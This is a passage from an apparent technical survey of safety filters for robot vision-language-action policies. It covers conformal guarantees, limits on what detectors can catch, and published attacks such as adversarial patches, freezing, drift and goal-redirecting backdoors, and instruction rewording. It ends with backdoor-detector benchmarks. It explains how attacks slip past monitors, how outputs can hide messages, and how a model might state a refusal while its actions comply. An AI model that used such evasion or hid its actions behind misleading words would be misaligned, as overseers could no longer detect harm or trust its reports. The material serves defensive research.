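Barber and colleagues' own theorem is more general because it also covers calibration cases that each come from a different distribution and depend on one another. For independent cases that all lie at distance d from the new one, its bound on the loss is 2d − d², or 84 percentage points when d = 0.6. The bound α + d is tighter because it assumes that all calibration cases come from the same distribution.

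Changes to the input affect the guarantee only if they change the risk score. A new tablecloth may make every camera image different from those in the calibration set, so d between the images is close to 1. If the tablecloth does not affect the risk score, d between the scores is close to zero and the guarantee still holds. Engineers can therefore measure d on the scores, where it is never larger than on the inputs.

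Even that can exaggerate the problem. Suppose the calibration scores are equally likely to be 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95, and a new attack shifts each of them up by 0.01. No score occurs in both groups, so d is 1 and the bound is useless. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) instead uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between the two groups' shares of scores below any one cut-off. In this example the distance is 0.1, so a 5% bound on the miss rate rises only to 15%.

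Both distances depend on the new attack, so engineers can't calculate them for an attack that nobody has seen. Barber and colleagues state that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a new distribution unlike the calibration data.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

One possible assumption is that engineers know how the new inputs differ from the old ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case with input x the weight

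w(x) = probability of x in the new data / probability of x in the calibration data.

If pouring tasks are twice as common in the new data, weighted conformal prediction counts each pouring case twice when setting the threshold. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, which they resampled to create a known shift. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases, and the weighted version covered 90.8%.

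A new attack violates the theorem's conditions in several ways. Engineers must know the ratio w or estimate it from many examples of the new inputs, but they have no examples of an attack that nobody has used yet. Every new input must also be possible in the calibration data, because computing w would otherwise mean dividing by zero. A backdoor trigger that never appeared during calibration breaks this condition. Finally, the relation between inputs and outcomes must stay the same, but if someone plants a backdoor after calibration, the policy may respond to the same image with a different action.

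As *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes, this method also assumes that the new distribution doesn't depend on which calibration cases the engineers drew. An attacker who learns the filter's threshold and designs an attack to stay below it violates this assumption as well.

Even if the ratio is known, the filter may not be useful. Suppose all 99 harmful calibration cases have weight 1 and the new case has weight 10. The new case then has 10/109, or 9.2%, of the total weight. That is more than the 5% allowed for misses, so the filter has to block the case whatever its score.

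Barber and colleagues use weights that engineers fix beforehand, for instance by giving each case 99% of the weight of the one after it. These weights work well when change is gradual. On two and a half years of Australian electricity data, they raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%, against a target of 90%. After a sudden change, the loss of coverage is at most 0.99^k, where k is the number of calibration cases collected since the change. For the first case of a new attack, k is zero, so coverage could be lost completely. The maximum loss falls below 5 percentage points only after about 300 cases, all of which engineers would have to recognise and label.

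### A limit on every detector

A filter calibrated on normal runs doesn't need examples of attacks, but its detection rate has a limit of its own. Let D be the total variation distance between normal and attacked behaviour, measured on the inputs that the filter receives. "The filter raises an alarm" is again an event, so its probability under attack can exceed its probability in normal operation by at most D:

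detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + D.

With a false-alarm rate of 5% and D = 0.1, no filter can detect more than 15% of attacks, regardless of its network or how much data it was trained on. The following example reaches this limit.

| Motion | Normal runs | Attacked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 70% | 65% |
| Hesitant | 25% | 20% |
| Trembling | 5% | 15% |

A filter that stops trembling motion has a false-alarm rate of 5% and detects 15% of attacks. If it also stops hesitant motion, it detects 35% of attacks but interrupts 30% of normal runs.

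Adding a sensor can increase D, but a better score cannot, because processing the inputs adds no information about whether an attack is under way. Kim and colleagues compared filters with different sensors in a test without attacks. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. The filter failed in 17 of 20 trials when it used only an ordinary camera, but never failed when it also had an infrared camera.

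Kim and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell from each kind of image whether the wax was too hot. Its balanced accuracy was 63% with the ordinary camera and 98% with the infrared one. The highest possible balanced accuracy is (1 + D)/2, where D is measured here between images of safe wax and images of overheated wax, so these results suggest a D of at least 0.25 for the ordinary camera and 0.97 for the infrared one.

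An attacker can keep D small by making the robot move as it normally does. If only the object in the gripper is wrong, D is close to 0 for a filter that uses only joint commands, but it may be close to 1 for a filter that also identifies the object and uses the instruction. Some harmful acts are hard to disguise, since an arm that swings into a person has to follow a different path from one that doesn't.

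### Evidence from many steps

Adding up evidence over an episode, as the CUSUM test does, can reveal a difference that is small at each step. Suppose the steps are independent, and 5% look unusual in normal operation and 10% under attack. D for a single step is 0.05, so a filter that uses one step and has a false-alarm rate of 5% detects at most 10% of attacks. Over 200 steps (10 seconds at 20 commands a second), a normal run averages 10 unusual steps and an attacked run averages 20. A filter that raises an alarm at the sixteenth unusual step interrupts 4.4% of normal runs and detects 86% of attacks.

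Barber and colleagues give a similar example with coin tosses whose chance of heads alternates between slightly above and slightly below one half. A single toss gives almost no evidence of the alternation, but a long enough sequence reveals it with near certainty.

However, the filter may detect an attack too late. In the first second of the robot example, a filter that raises an alarm at four unusual steps detects only 13% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. An attack that needs just one movement, such as opening the gripper above someone's hand, may be over before the filter has enough evidence.

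An attacker can also slow the accumulation by keeping the distance at each step small. For n independent steps, the total distance is at most n times the distance for one step. If the distance for one step is 0.001, the total after 50 steps is at most 0.05, and a filter with a 5% false-alarm rate detects at most 10% of attacks.

### Attackers who search and retry

The miss rate describes a harmful case drawn at random, but an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. If a filter misses a share m of cases and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

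1 − (1 − m)^k.

With a 5% miss rate, 20 tries give a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The table shows how the chance grows.

| Miss rate | 20 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

In practice, an attacker's attempts are rarely independent, because a filter's misses can cluster in one kind of case. An attacker who never tries that kind of case may never succeed, but one who has succeeded once can probably succeed again.

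An attacker can break exchangeability just by selecting among familiar kinds of harmful chunks. Suppose an attacker draws 20 harmful chunks from the same source as the calibration set and uses only the one with the lowest risk score. Each of the 20 is exchangeable with the calibration cases before selection, but the one used is not, because it was chosen for its low score. The distance d between the distribution of its score and that of an ordinary harmful chunk's score is 0.81.

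Operators can limit how many times an attacker can try on a real robot. If the filter misses 5% of attacks and the robot shuts down until it is inspected after the third blocked attack, the attacker has a 14% chance of success within three tries. The limit doesn't help against someone who has a copy of the filter and can search in simulation, where failed tries raise no alarm.

### Adjusting the threshold after each error

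If attacks come repeatedly, a filter could learn from its mistakes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α in the threshold calculation with a value α_t that changes after each case:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

For a filter calibrated on harmful cases, err_t is 1 if the filter let harmful case t through and 0 if it blocked the case. The constant γ sets how fast the threshold adapts. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, each miss lowers α_t by 0.00475 and makes the filter stricter. Each blocked case raises α_t by 0.00025.

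The method needs no assumptions about where the cases come from. If α_t starts at α, the share of misses after T cases differs from the target by at most

(max(α, 1 − α) + γ) / (γT),

which is 191/T for these values. After 1,000 harmful cases, the miss rate could still be as high as 24%. It takes 19,100 cases to bring the bound within one percentage point of the target.

A new attack could therefore succeed many times before the filter adapts. Starting from 0.05, α_t falls below zero after 11 misses in a row, and the filter then blocks everything. Nineteen blocked attacks undo the effect of one miss, so crude attacks that the filter easily catches gradually loosen it again. In the long run, one attack in 20 gets through, because the method steers the error rate toward 5%, not zero.

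Adaptive conformal inference also needs feedback on whether each decision was correct. Gibbs and Candès tested it on daily swings in stock prices, where the right answer was soon available. It kept its coverage near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed threshold failed. A robot's filter gets much poorer feedback. If it blocks a chunk of actions, the robot never executes them, so nobody sees whether they would have caused harm. If it lets a harmful chunk through, the mistake may come to light through an injury.

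*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this average over the stream of cases as a weaker guarantee, for use when a large and unknown shift rules out the other extensions. Gibbs and Candès also gave a bound for shorter periods, but it required engineers to know the size of the shift, among other things. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes these requirements, which it describes as unrealistic in practice, but its method still learns from observed errors.

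A tight long-run guarantee also has a drawback in normal operation, because the adaptive method above has to keep moving its threshold even when nothing has changed. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) compares adaptive methods with an ideal one that knows the distribution and makes errors with probability exactly α. Over a million cases with α = 0.05, chance alone gives the ideal method's error count a standard deviation of about 218. The adaptive method must stay within 191 errors of the target, so it has to adjust its threshold to offset chance variation.

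Gui and colleagues proved that this disadvantage disappears, up to a constant factor, if the permitted deviation grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of cases, T. Their method uses the ordinary conformal threshold and departs from it only when the error count would otherwise go outside the permitted range. A filter that may deviate by √T would therefore behave normally when there are no attacks. But in 10,000 harmful cases, it could let through 100 more attacks than its target of 500, and the attacker could choose which ones.

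### Stating a limit on the perturbation

Robust conformal prediction also protects the first case, without feedback, if engineers can state how much an attacker can change the input. Gendler and colleagues assume that the attacker starts from an ordinary image x, exchangeable with the calibration images, and adds a perturbation of size at most δ. The size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

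They first smooth the score S, which has to lie between 0 and 1. The software adds random Gaussian noise v with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, averages their scores and applies Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function:

smoothed score = Φ⁻¹(average of S(x + v)).

A perturbation of size δ can change this smoothed score by at most δ/σ. If engineers move the threshold by δ/σ, the original guarantee therefore holds for every attack of size up to δ, whatever method the attacker uses.

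Suppose an action filter normally blocks chunks with an average risk above 0.40, which is −0.25 after the transformation. If δ equals σ, an attacker can lower the smoothed score by 1, so the threshold has to drop to −1.25. The filter then blocks every chunk whose average risk is above about 0.11. If δ is twice σ, it blocks every chunk above 0.012 and probably interrupts most normal work.

Engineers who keep the original threshold can still use the calculation to estimate how much an attack could raise the miss rate. If 40 of 99 harmful calibration examples score within δ/σ above the threshold, an attack of size δ could raise the miss rate from 5% to about 45%.

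Smoothing also takes time. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, showed that Gendler and colleagues' guarantee is invalid if the software estimates the average from a limited number of noisy copies, as it has to in practice. Their correction adds a margin of

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

for N copies, where β is the accepted chance that the estimate is off by more than this. With β = 0.001 and 256 copies, the margin is 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 34,500 copies. At the 32 milliseconds that Safe-Guard needs to predict and score one chunk, even 256 copies would take 8 seconds if the computer processed them one at a time.

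With this correction alone, the method often returned every possible label, which is useless. Yan and colleagues then changed the score and the training, which made the prediction sets up to 17 times smaller. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy of each input. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) computes bounds on the network's output instead of smoothing, and can also handle other measures of an attack's size.

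All these methods still need a stated limit on the perturbation's size, and many attacks on robots would exceed any practical one. In a camera image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values each on a scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation of size 0.5 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about 0.0013, far too little to notice. A white sticker that covers 20 by 20 black pixels changes 1,200 values by 1 and has a size of about 35, 70 times as large. A reworded instruction has no size in pixels. If an attacker has planted a backdoor, the policy itself has changed, and a limit on the trigger's size doesn't limit how far the resulting movement differs from a normal one.

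### Attacks that no fast filter can recognise

The limit of α + D concerns the information in the filter's inputs. Even if that information is enough, extracting it may take too much computation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this for filters on language models, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Ball and colleagues' main theorem concerns filters that check the prompt. It uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but can be solved only by a long series of calculations that must run one after another. They describe a model that finds such a puzzle hidden in an ordinary-looking prompt, solves it and follows the harmful instruction inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. A filter with unlimited time could, so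 D may be close to 1 while every fast filter does little better than guessing.

In a variant of the theorem, the attacker and the model share a secret key. The filter then fails even if it is slower than the model, as long as its running time stays within practical bounds. This resembles a backdoor whose trigger only the attacker and the policy can recognise.

Several of these assumptions fit robots. Companies may use policies whose weights they cannot inspect, and a filter usually has less time than the policy. Camera images vary enough to hide a message, although a short instruction such as "put the banana in the drawer" has little room for one. But the theorems show only that such models can exist. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof behaves in a contrived way, and the proof gives no reason to think that an ordinary VLA could solve these puzzles.

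The theorems about prompts also don't cover filters that check actions. A policy may recognise a trigger that no input filter can find, but it then has to move the robot, and an action filter can check that movement.

In a separate theorem about output filters, Ball and colleagues proved that a model can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The model hides a message in the random choices it makes while generating. A robot policy that always picks its most likely token makes no random choices, so it cannot hide a message this way, but a policy that samples its tokens or starts from random noise could.

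The theorem also assumes that neither the model nor the filter can directly determine how harmful an output is. In the proof, the harm depends on the hidden message, so judging it means solving the puzzle. That could describe a robot whose movements leak secret information to an observer, but not a collision, which depends on where the arm goes. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. A filter can check a joint's speed against a limit with a single comparison, and no hidden message changes the result. The theorem is more relevant to harm that nobody can judge from the movement and the scene, such as when a robot assembles a part that fails weeks later.

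## What different attacks do to the stream of actions

An action filter can detect an attack only if the attack changes something the filter measures, and published attacks change a robot's movements in very different ways. For filtering, how an attack changes the actions matters more than its timing, which Li and colleagues use to classify attacks, because a backdoor and a sticker in the camera's view can produce the same motion.

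Experiments on these attacks mainly measure how often the task fails or the attacker achieves their goal. The table below gives the likely trace of each pattern in the stream of actions, inferred from the robot's behaviour rather than measured. The entropy column applies only to policies that choose tokens.

| Pattern | Speed | Jerk | Reversals | Token entropy | Fixed-rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
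| Motion that ruins the task | Often high | High if erratic, low if steady | Many if erratic, few if steady | High or low | Likely |
| No motion | Zero | Zero after the stop | None | Probably low | None, unless a rule sets a deadline |
| Small deviations that add up | Almost normal | Almost normal | Normal | Probably low | None, unless the drift reaches an obstacle |
| Smooth pursuit of the wrong goal | Normal | Normal | Normal | Probably low | Only if a rule protects that place or object |
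| One ordinary action at the wrong moment | Normal | Normal | Normal | Probably low | Only if a rule covers that action |

### Motion that ruins the task

An adversarial patch is a pattern placed in a camera's view to mislead a model. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of patch on OpenVLA. One pushed the robot's movements as far as possible from the correct ones, one turned its hand away from the intended direction, and one held parts of the action at a value the attacker chose. Task failure rates reached 100% in simulation and 43% on a physical robot.

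Failure rates need a baseline, because OpenVLA often fails without any attack. In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) list average failure rates of 100%, 90% and 93% for the three patches on LIBERO tasks. Without an attack, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time on average in their tests, and 46% of the time on the longest tasks. These rates also don't measure how dangerous the motion was, since a robot that waves its arm above an empty table and one that hits somebody both count as failures.

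To measure the motion itself, Wang and colleagues define the normalized action discrepancy, which for one movement dimension is

discrepancy = |actual − correct| / largest possible deviation from the correct value.

Suppose forward displacement can range from −0.05 to 0.05 metres and the correct value is 0.02. The farthest possible value is −0.05, which is 0.07 away. If the attacked policy outputs −0.015, the discrepancy is 0.035 / 0.07 = 0.5. A filter cannot compute this number while the robot is working, because it doesn't know the correct movement.

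A large deviation can look smooth. If the hand should move slowly forwards throughout, the value farthest from the correct action is −0.05 at every step. If a patch makes OpenVLA output that value, at six steps a second, the hand moves steadily backwards at 30 cm a second. The reversal rate and jerk would be low after the first step, so a filter that relies on them might miss the attack. But a stricter speed limit would slow the arm, and a boundary around the workspace would stop it.

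*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that makes the arm's path more curved. The patch lowered task success in simulation and on physical robots. A gently curving path may also raise few alarms, because each movement differs little from the one before.

*BadVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor that probably causes more noticeable motion. Across four groups of LIBERO tasks, backdoored versions of OpenVLA succeeded in 93% to 100% of runs without the trigger and in 0% to 5% with it. According to the paper, the trigger produces internal features unlike any that the rest of the network learned to act on, so the actions become incoherent or random. Random actions should raise both jerk and the reversal rate, which was Gupta's best predictor of ordinary failures. The effect on token entropy is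 harder to predict, because unfamiliar features can make a network either uncertain or wrongly confident.

### No motion at all

*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies manipulated images that make a policy output its signal for stopping or doing nothing, whatever the user's instruction. The attack succeeded in 76.2% of cases on average, with rates of 95.4% for OpenVLA, 73.3% for SpatialVLA and 59.8% for π0. Random noise never froze SpatialVLA or π0, but it froze OpenVLA in 8.3% of cases, so some of OpenVLA's freezes may not need a carefully designed attack.

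Most action filters look for high values of measures such as speed, jerk or disagreement between plans. A frozen robot has the lowest possible value on all of these. If the policy ends its output before producing any movement, a filter placed after decoding may not receive an action chunk to check.

Freezing can also last longer than other attacks because a robot that stands still keeps the same camera view. When an attack makes the arm move, the view often changes, which can weaken the effect of the manipulated image. Wang and colleagues also argue that people and safety monitors could mistake a frozen robot for one that is on standby or has finished its task. They don't measure how often this would happen, but the argument is plausible for any monitor that uses only the actions, since all three cases produce the same actions.

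A timer could raise an alarm if the robot hasn't moved for ten seconds, but it would need a way to detect whether the task is finished. Even after a correct alarm, the usual fallback of stopping the robot doesn't help, because the robot has already stopped. This matters most when inaction is harmful, for example if a robot stops in the middle of surgery.

### Small deviations that add up

In *SilentDrift*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) describe a backdoor that adds a small error to each movement in a chunk. Policies often output movements relative to the hand's current position, so the errors add up:

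final error = e₁ + e₂ + … + e_K.

An attack that adds a 1 mm error in the same direction at each of 50 steps moves the hand 5 cm off course, enough to miss a cup. If the hand normally moves forwards 1 cm per step and the error points sideways, the attack changes the hand's speed by only 0.5% and its direction by about 6 degrees. No limit on individual movements would catch this without also interrupting a lot of normal work.

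The backdoor's trigger cut the success rate of a policy called VLA-Adapter from 95.3% to about 6.5%, and that of π0 from 92.4% to about 6.7%. These are relative drops of 93.2% and 92.7%. The robot usually missed its target narrowly, which looks like an ordinary mistake.

Chunking makes the attack stronger because the policy cannot correct the error until it receives its next picture. The attack was much less effective when the policy replanned after every movement than when it used chunks of four movements, and longer chunks made it somewhat stronger. Replanning more often offers some protection but takes more computation.

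Some policies smooth their commands by averaging overlapping chunks, which reduces noise but would not remove the drift. If ten independent errors each have a standard deviation of 1 mm, their average has a standard deviation of 0.32 mm. But if all ten errors are 1 mm in the same direction, their average is still 1 mm.

Xu and colleagues argue that filters based on speed, acceleration and jerk would miss the attack because the drift starts and ends gradually. Their evidence is that the added motion is mathematically smooth and that attacked runs look normal in video. An abrupt error might also escape a jerk filter, although they argue that it would be easy to detect because it would in theory cause infinite jerk. Real commands come at intervals, so the jerk would be finite. At 20 commands a second, suddenly adding 1 mm to every step changes the hand's velocity by 2 cm a second within 0.05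 seconds. That is an acceleration of 0.4 metres per second squared, which could fall within the normal variation of a robot's movements.

Even a filter that sums the actions across the whole chunk can't detect that the hand will end 5 cm off target without the target's position, which usually comes from a camera.

### Smooth pursuit of the wrong goal

The attack that Zhou and colleagues call GoBA makes the robot complete a different task. When a particular box was in view, the backdoored policies ignored their instruction, picked up the box and put it on the right side of the table. Zhou and colleagues counted separately the runs in which the robot touched nothing, those in which it tried to reach the attacker's goal, and those in which it succeeded. The averages over four groups of tasks were:

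| Policy | Touched nothing | Tried but failed | Completed the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| OpenVLA | 2.5% | 37% | 58.4% |

The failure rate for the original task does not show this difference. It was 100% for π0 and 98.9% for OpenVLA, close to the rates under BadVLA, although the behaviour was quite different. OpenVLA's failed grasps might raise the reversal rate as the arm tries again. π0's successful runs probably look like any other pick-and-place task. In a similar attack in *AttackVLA* (2025), the trigger starts a long sequence of actions the attacker chose.

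An attacker can also redirect a policy without a backdoor. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre et al., 2026) describes how to do this with small changes to the wording of an instruction. A person would still read the changed instruction as the original command, and it doesn't mention the attacker's goal. In one example, the instruction was to put a bowl on the stove, but the robot put it on a plate. An attack counted as successful only if the robot achieved the attacker's goal and failed the original one. Success rates were above 90% for seven of the nine policies, which included both token and flow-matching designs.

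Puthumanaillam and colleagues also prove a bound on where the robot ends up. They compare the attacked policy with a controller that performs the attacker's task reliably. Let ε_k be the difference between the two controllers' actions at step k, measured in the situations that the attacked robot actually reaches. After K steps, the difference between the final states is at most

L · (α^(K−1) ε₀ + α^(K−2) ε₁ + … + ε_{K−1}),

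where L and α describe how strongly actions and earlier differences affect later states. If every ε_k is small enough, the robot achieves the attacker's goal. The attacked robot can therefore succeed with almost the same actions as a robot that is properly carrying out the other task.

### The same movements under two instructions

Suppose a user tells a robot to put a plastic cup on a shelf to its left, but an attack makes it put the cup on a hot stove to its right. The robot grasps the cup, lifts it 15 cm, moves it 40 cm to the right in two seconds, lowers it 12 cm and opens the gripper. The motion is smooth, and the average sideways speed is only 20 cm a second.

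On another day, the stove is cold and the user asks the robot to put the cup on it. The robot makes exactly the same movements. We call this action sequence a and the score that a filter computes from it s(a).

| Instruction | Actions | Filter's score | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the cup on the shelf" | a | s(a) | Block |
| "Put the cup on the stove" | a | s(a) | Pass |

Any filter that uses only the actions has to make the same decision in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them, however much data it was trained on. Choosing at random wouldn't help, since the chance of blocking would be the same in both cases. In terms of the earlier limit on detection, the total variation distance between the two cases is zero.

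A filter could still catch the attack if the robot never has a good reason to put anything on the stove. Engineers could then forbid the area above the stove, or a filter trained on normal runs could flag the movement as unusual. But both solutions assume that the robot will never be instructed to use the stove, so they would interrupt normal work in a kitchen where it also puts pans there.

A filter needs the instruction to distinguish the two cases, and to judge the danger it also needs information on whether the stove is hot. The policy's token probabilities could provide some extra evidence, but little if the policy is equally confident in both cases. If the attacker has altered the wording of the instruction, the filter must also avoid misreading it in the same way the policy does.

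### One ordinary action at the wrong moment

The backdoor in *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves the robot's task unchanged but makes the gripper open too soon. In simulation, the researchers activated the trigger once the robot had lifted an object above a set height. With a visual trigger, the gripper opened within 50 milliseconds in about 99% of runs, taking 7 to 9 milliseconds on average. These times come from the simulator's clock and exclude the network's computing time. Without the trigger, the backdoored policy succeeded at its tasks about 99% as often as the normal policy.

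The attack succeeded in 20% of 200 trials on a physical arm controlled by π0-FAST. Xu, Li and colleagues link the lower rate to the moving camera, which changed where the trigger appeared in the image. The simulated result therefore overstates how reliable this attack would be on a real robot, but a 20% success rate is still serious if the robot is holding a knife.

An attack that makes the robot drop an object needs to change only the gripper command, so the arm's speed, jerk and reversal rate can stay normal until the object falls. Every pick-and-place task includes a command to open the gripper, so that command isn't unusual either. A filter that ignores timing and the object's position cannot distinguish a drop from a normal release. AEGIS, which constrains only the gripper's distance from an obstacle, would also let the command through.

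The filter also has little time to collect evidence. An object dropped from 30 cm hits the table after about a quarter of a second, or five commands at 20 commands a second. Blocking later commands won't undo the drop, so the filter has to stop the first one.

Xu, Li and colleagues suggest checking whether a gripper command agrees with the robot's state or force readings before the robot executes it. For example, a rule could let the gripper open only when the object is within 2 cm of a surface. This would stop most mid-air drops, whatever caused them. But it would also stop the robot from handing a cup to a person, and it would still let the robot leave a plastic cup on a hot stove.

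### When a model's words and actions disagree

Some VLAs also write text, such as an explanation of what they are about to do. A person or another model could check this text before the robot moves, but the check works only if the text matches the actions. A model could write that it refuses a dangerous request and still output actions that carry it out. The arm might then move smoothly and competently, with no sign of the refusal in its actions.

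An attack can change a model's actions without changing the text it writes. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on Alpamayo, a driving model that writes a reason for its planned path. The attacks altered the model's camera images in 154 recorded traffic scenes. In 52.6% of the scenes, the written reason stayed the same word for word, but the new path would have hit a recorded road user that the original path avoided. The rate was 35.1% when the attacks changed only a small area of the front camera's image. In tests on InstructVLA, a model for robot arms, the text stayed identical in 85% of cases while the actions changed.

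The driving results compare planned paths with recorded traffic, so other drivers could not react and no real car followed the planned paths. But they show that an unchanged explanation does not mean the action is unchanged. Even without an attack, Alpamayo's explanations were only loosely connected to its actions. In 84.3% of 1,181 recordings, a language model given only the explanations correctly predicted whether the car would stop. Yet one common explanation, about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead, accompanied planned paths from 10 to 208 metres long.

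These experiments concern explanations, not refusals, so they don't show how often a model refuses in words and then acts anyway. That mismatch would be easier to catch than the one in the driving tests, because a system that recognises a refusal can block all movement that follows without judging whether the movement is dangerous. When the text says the car will keep its distance, the system also has to check whether the planned path does so.

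## Detection rates measured across different attacks and tasks

BadVLA makes a robot move incoherently, GoBA makes it pursue the wrong goal, and DropVLA makes it open the gripper too soon. A detector that catches one of these backdoors may therefore miss the others. *TMT*, from October 2026, compared eleven detectors on all three, including on tasks missing from the detectors' training data. Each detector can raise an alarm whenever the policy plans a new chunk of actions, so an action filter could use the alarm to block that chunk.

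### How TMT works

TMT, the detector that the paper introduces, learns only from runs without a trigger and monitors the policy's internal features in two ways. Its token branch examines the vectors that enter the language model. During training, the software mixes these vectors X with random noise ε in varying proportions, and a small network f learns to predict ε − X from the mixture. If the mixture contains no noise, the best prediction is −X, because ε is zero on average. At run time the branch therefore gives the network the unmixed vectors and computes

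score = ‖X + f(X)‖² / (N · d),

where N is the number of vectors and d is their length. The network also receives the average vector from the previous planning step. Its errors should be small on familiar inputs and larger on unfamiliar ones.

This works only if the network doesn't learn the general rule, because −X is the right answer for every input, with or without a trigger. Random network distillation has the same weakness. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) acknowledges that a predictor could in theory copy the fixed network perfectly on any input, and its error would then not distinguish new inputs from familiar ones.

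TMT's layer branch uses a second network to predict how the language model's vectors change from one layer to the next. The branch's score is the average error of the few tokens with the largest errors, so a trigger that affects only a small part of the image can still raise it.

The researchers set both thresholds from the highest scores in normal runs. The token branch's threshold is the 99th percentile of these scores plus a margin. TMT raises an alarm if either branch exceeds its threshold.

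### Three backdoors on seven new tasks

The main test used OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs chunks of movements, and LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks. The detectors learned from normal runs of three tasks and were tested on attacks on the others. Judging by the reported percentages, the tests covered 350 attacked runs each for BadVLA and GoBA and 250 for DropVLA.

Five of the ten methods compared with TMT are backdoor detectors. STRIP and TeCo disturb the camera image and check how the policy's predictions change. DeDe measures how badly a decoder reconstructs the input, and DUP-MS measures how far internal features lie from normal ones. TrustVLA looks for unusual patterns of uncertainty inside the policy.

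The other five detect anomalies or failures. RND applies random network distillation to the robot's state, and ReDiffuser uses a version from a planning system. FIPER also requires disagreement among sampled movements. Deep SVDD measures the distance from the centre of the normal data, and LogpZO models which combinations of camera image and robot state are normal.

Each cell below gives the AUROC, the percentage of attacked runs detected, and the percentage of normal runs that triggered a false alarm, all measured on new tasks.

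| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.77 / 23 / 0 | 0.94 / 4 / 0 | 0.75 / 1 / 2 |
| TeCo | 0.25 / 1 / 8 | 0.66 / 6 / 1 | 0.67 / 6 / 2 |
| DeDe | 0.54 / 1 / 3 | 0.63 / 2 / 7 | 0.37 / 0 / 0 |
| DUP-MS | 0.00 / 0 / 0 | 0.84 / 5 / 0 | 0.57 / 2 / 2 |
| TrustVLA | 1.00 / 100 / 1 | 0.27 / 18 / 51 | 0.48 / 0 / 0 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.03 / 0 / 44 | 0.34 / 43 / 43 | 0.64 / 20 / 17 |
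| RND | 0.45 / 1 / 9 | 0.19 / 1 / 37 | 0.59 / 17 / 30 |
| ReDiffuser | 1.00 / 100 / 4 | 0.63 / 15 / 0 | 0.72 / 23 / 0 |
| LogpZO | 0.50 / 0 / 3 | 0.14 / 0 / 41 | 0.32 / 10 / 40 |
| FIPER | 0.00 / 0 / 2 | 0.30 / 5 / 1 | 0.96 / 26 / 0 |
| TMT | 1.00 / 100 / 1 | 0.98 / 83 / 9 | 1.00 / 74 / 0 |

ReDiffuser detected every BadVLA run but only 15% of GoBA runs and 23% of DropVLA runs. Testing it on BadVLA alone would have made it look nearly perfect. TMT detected 100%, 83% and 74% of runs on the same three attacks, in that order.

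The researchers also ran the test with detectors trained on normal runs of all the tasks. Comparing the two tests helps separate the effect of a new task from that of the attack. The table shows some of the more informative pairs, in the same format.

| Detector and attack | All tasks familiar | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TrustVLA, GoBA | 0.33 / 19 / 22 | 0.27 / 18 / 51 |
| STRIP, GoBA | 0.95 / 80 / 3 | 0.94 / 4 / 0 |
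| RND, GoBA | 0.97 / 86 / 3 | 0.19 / 1 / 37 |
| FIPER, BadVLA | 0.89 / 30 / 5 | 0.00 / 0 / 2 |
| ReDiffuser, GoBA | 0.98 / 69 / 4 | 0.63 / 15 / 0 |
| ReDiffuser, DropVLA | 0.98 / 94 / 9 | 0.72 / 23 / 0 |
| TMT, GoBA | 1.00 / 95 / 1 | 0.98 / 83 / 9 |
| TMT, DropVLA | 1.00 / 100 / 1 | 1.00 / 74 / 0 |

When all tasks were familiar, ReDiffuser's detection rate was 31 percentage points lower on GoBA than on BadVLA, and it fell another 54 points on new tasks. On DropVLA, the rate was 6 points lower than on BadVLA with familiar tasks and fell another 71 points on new ones. TMT's detection rate on GoBA was 5 points lower with familiar tasks and fell another 12 on new ones. On DropVLA, it was no lower with familiar tasks but fell 26 points on new ones. The split between the effects of the attack and of new tasks is approximate, because the two tests used different sets of runs and different thresholds.

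### When the score does not respond to the attack

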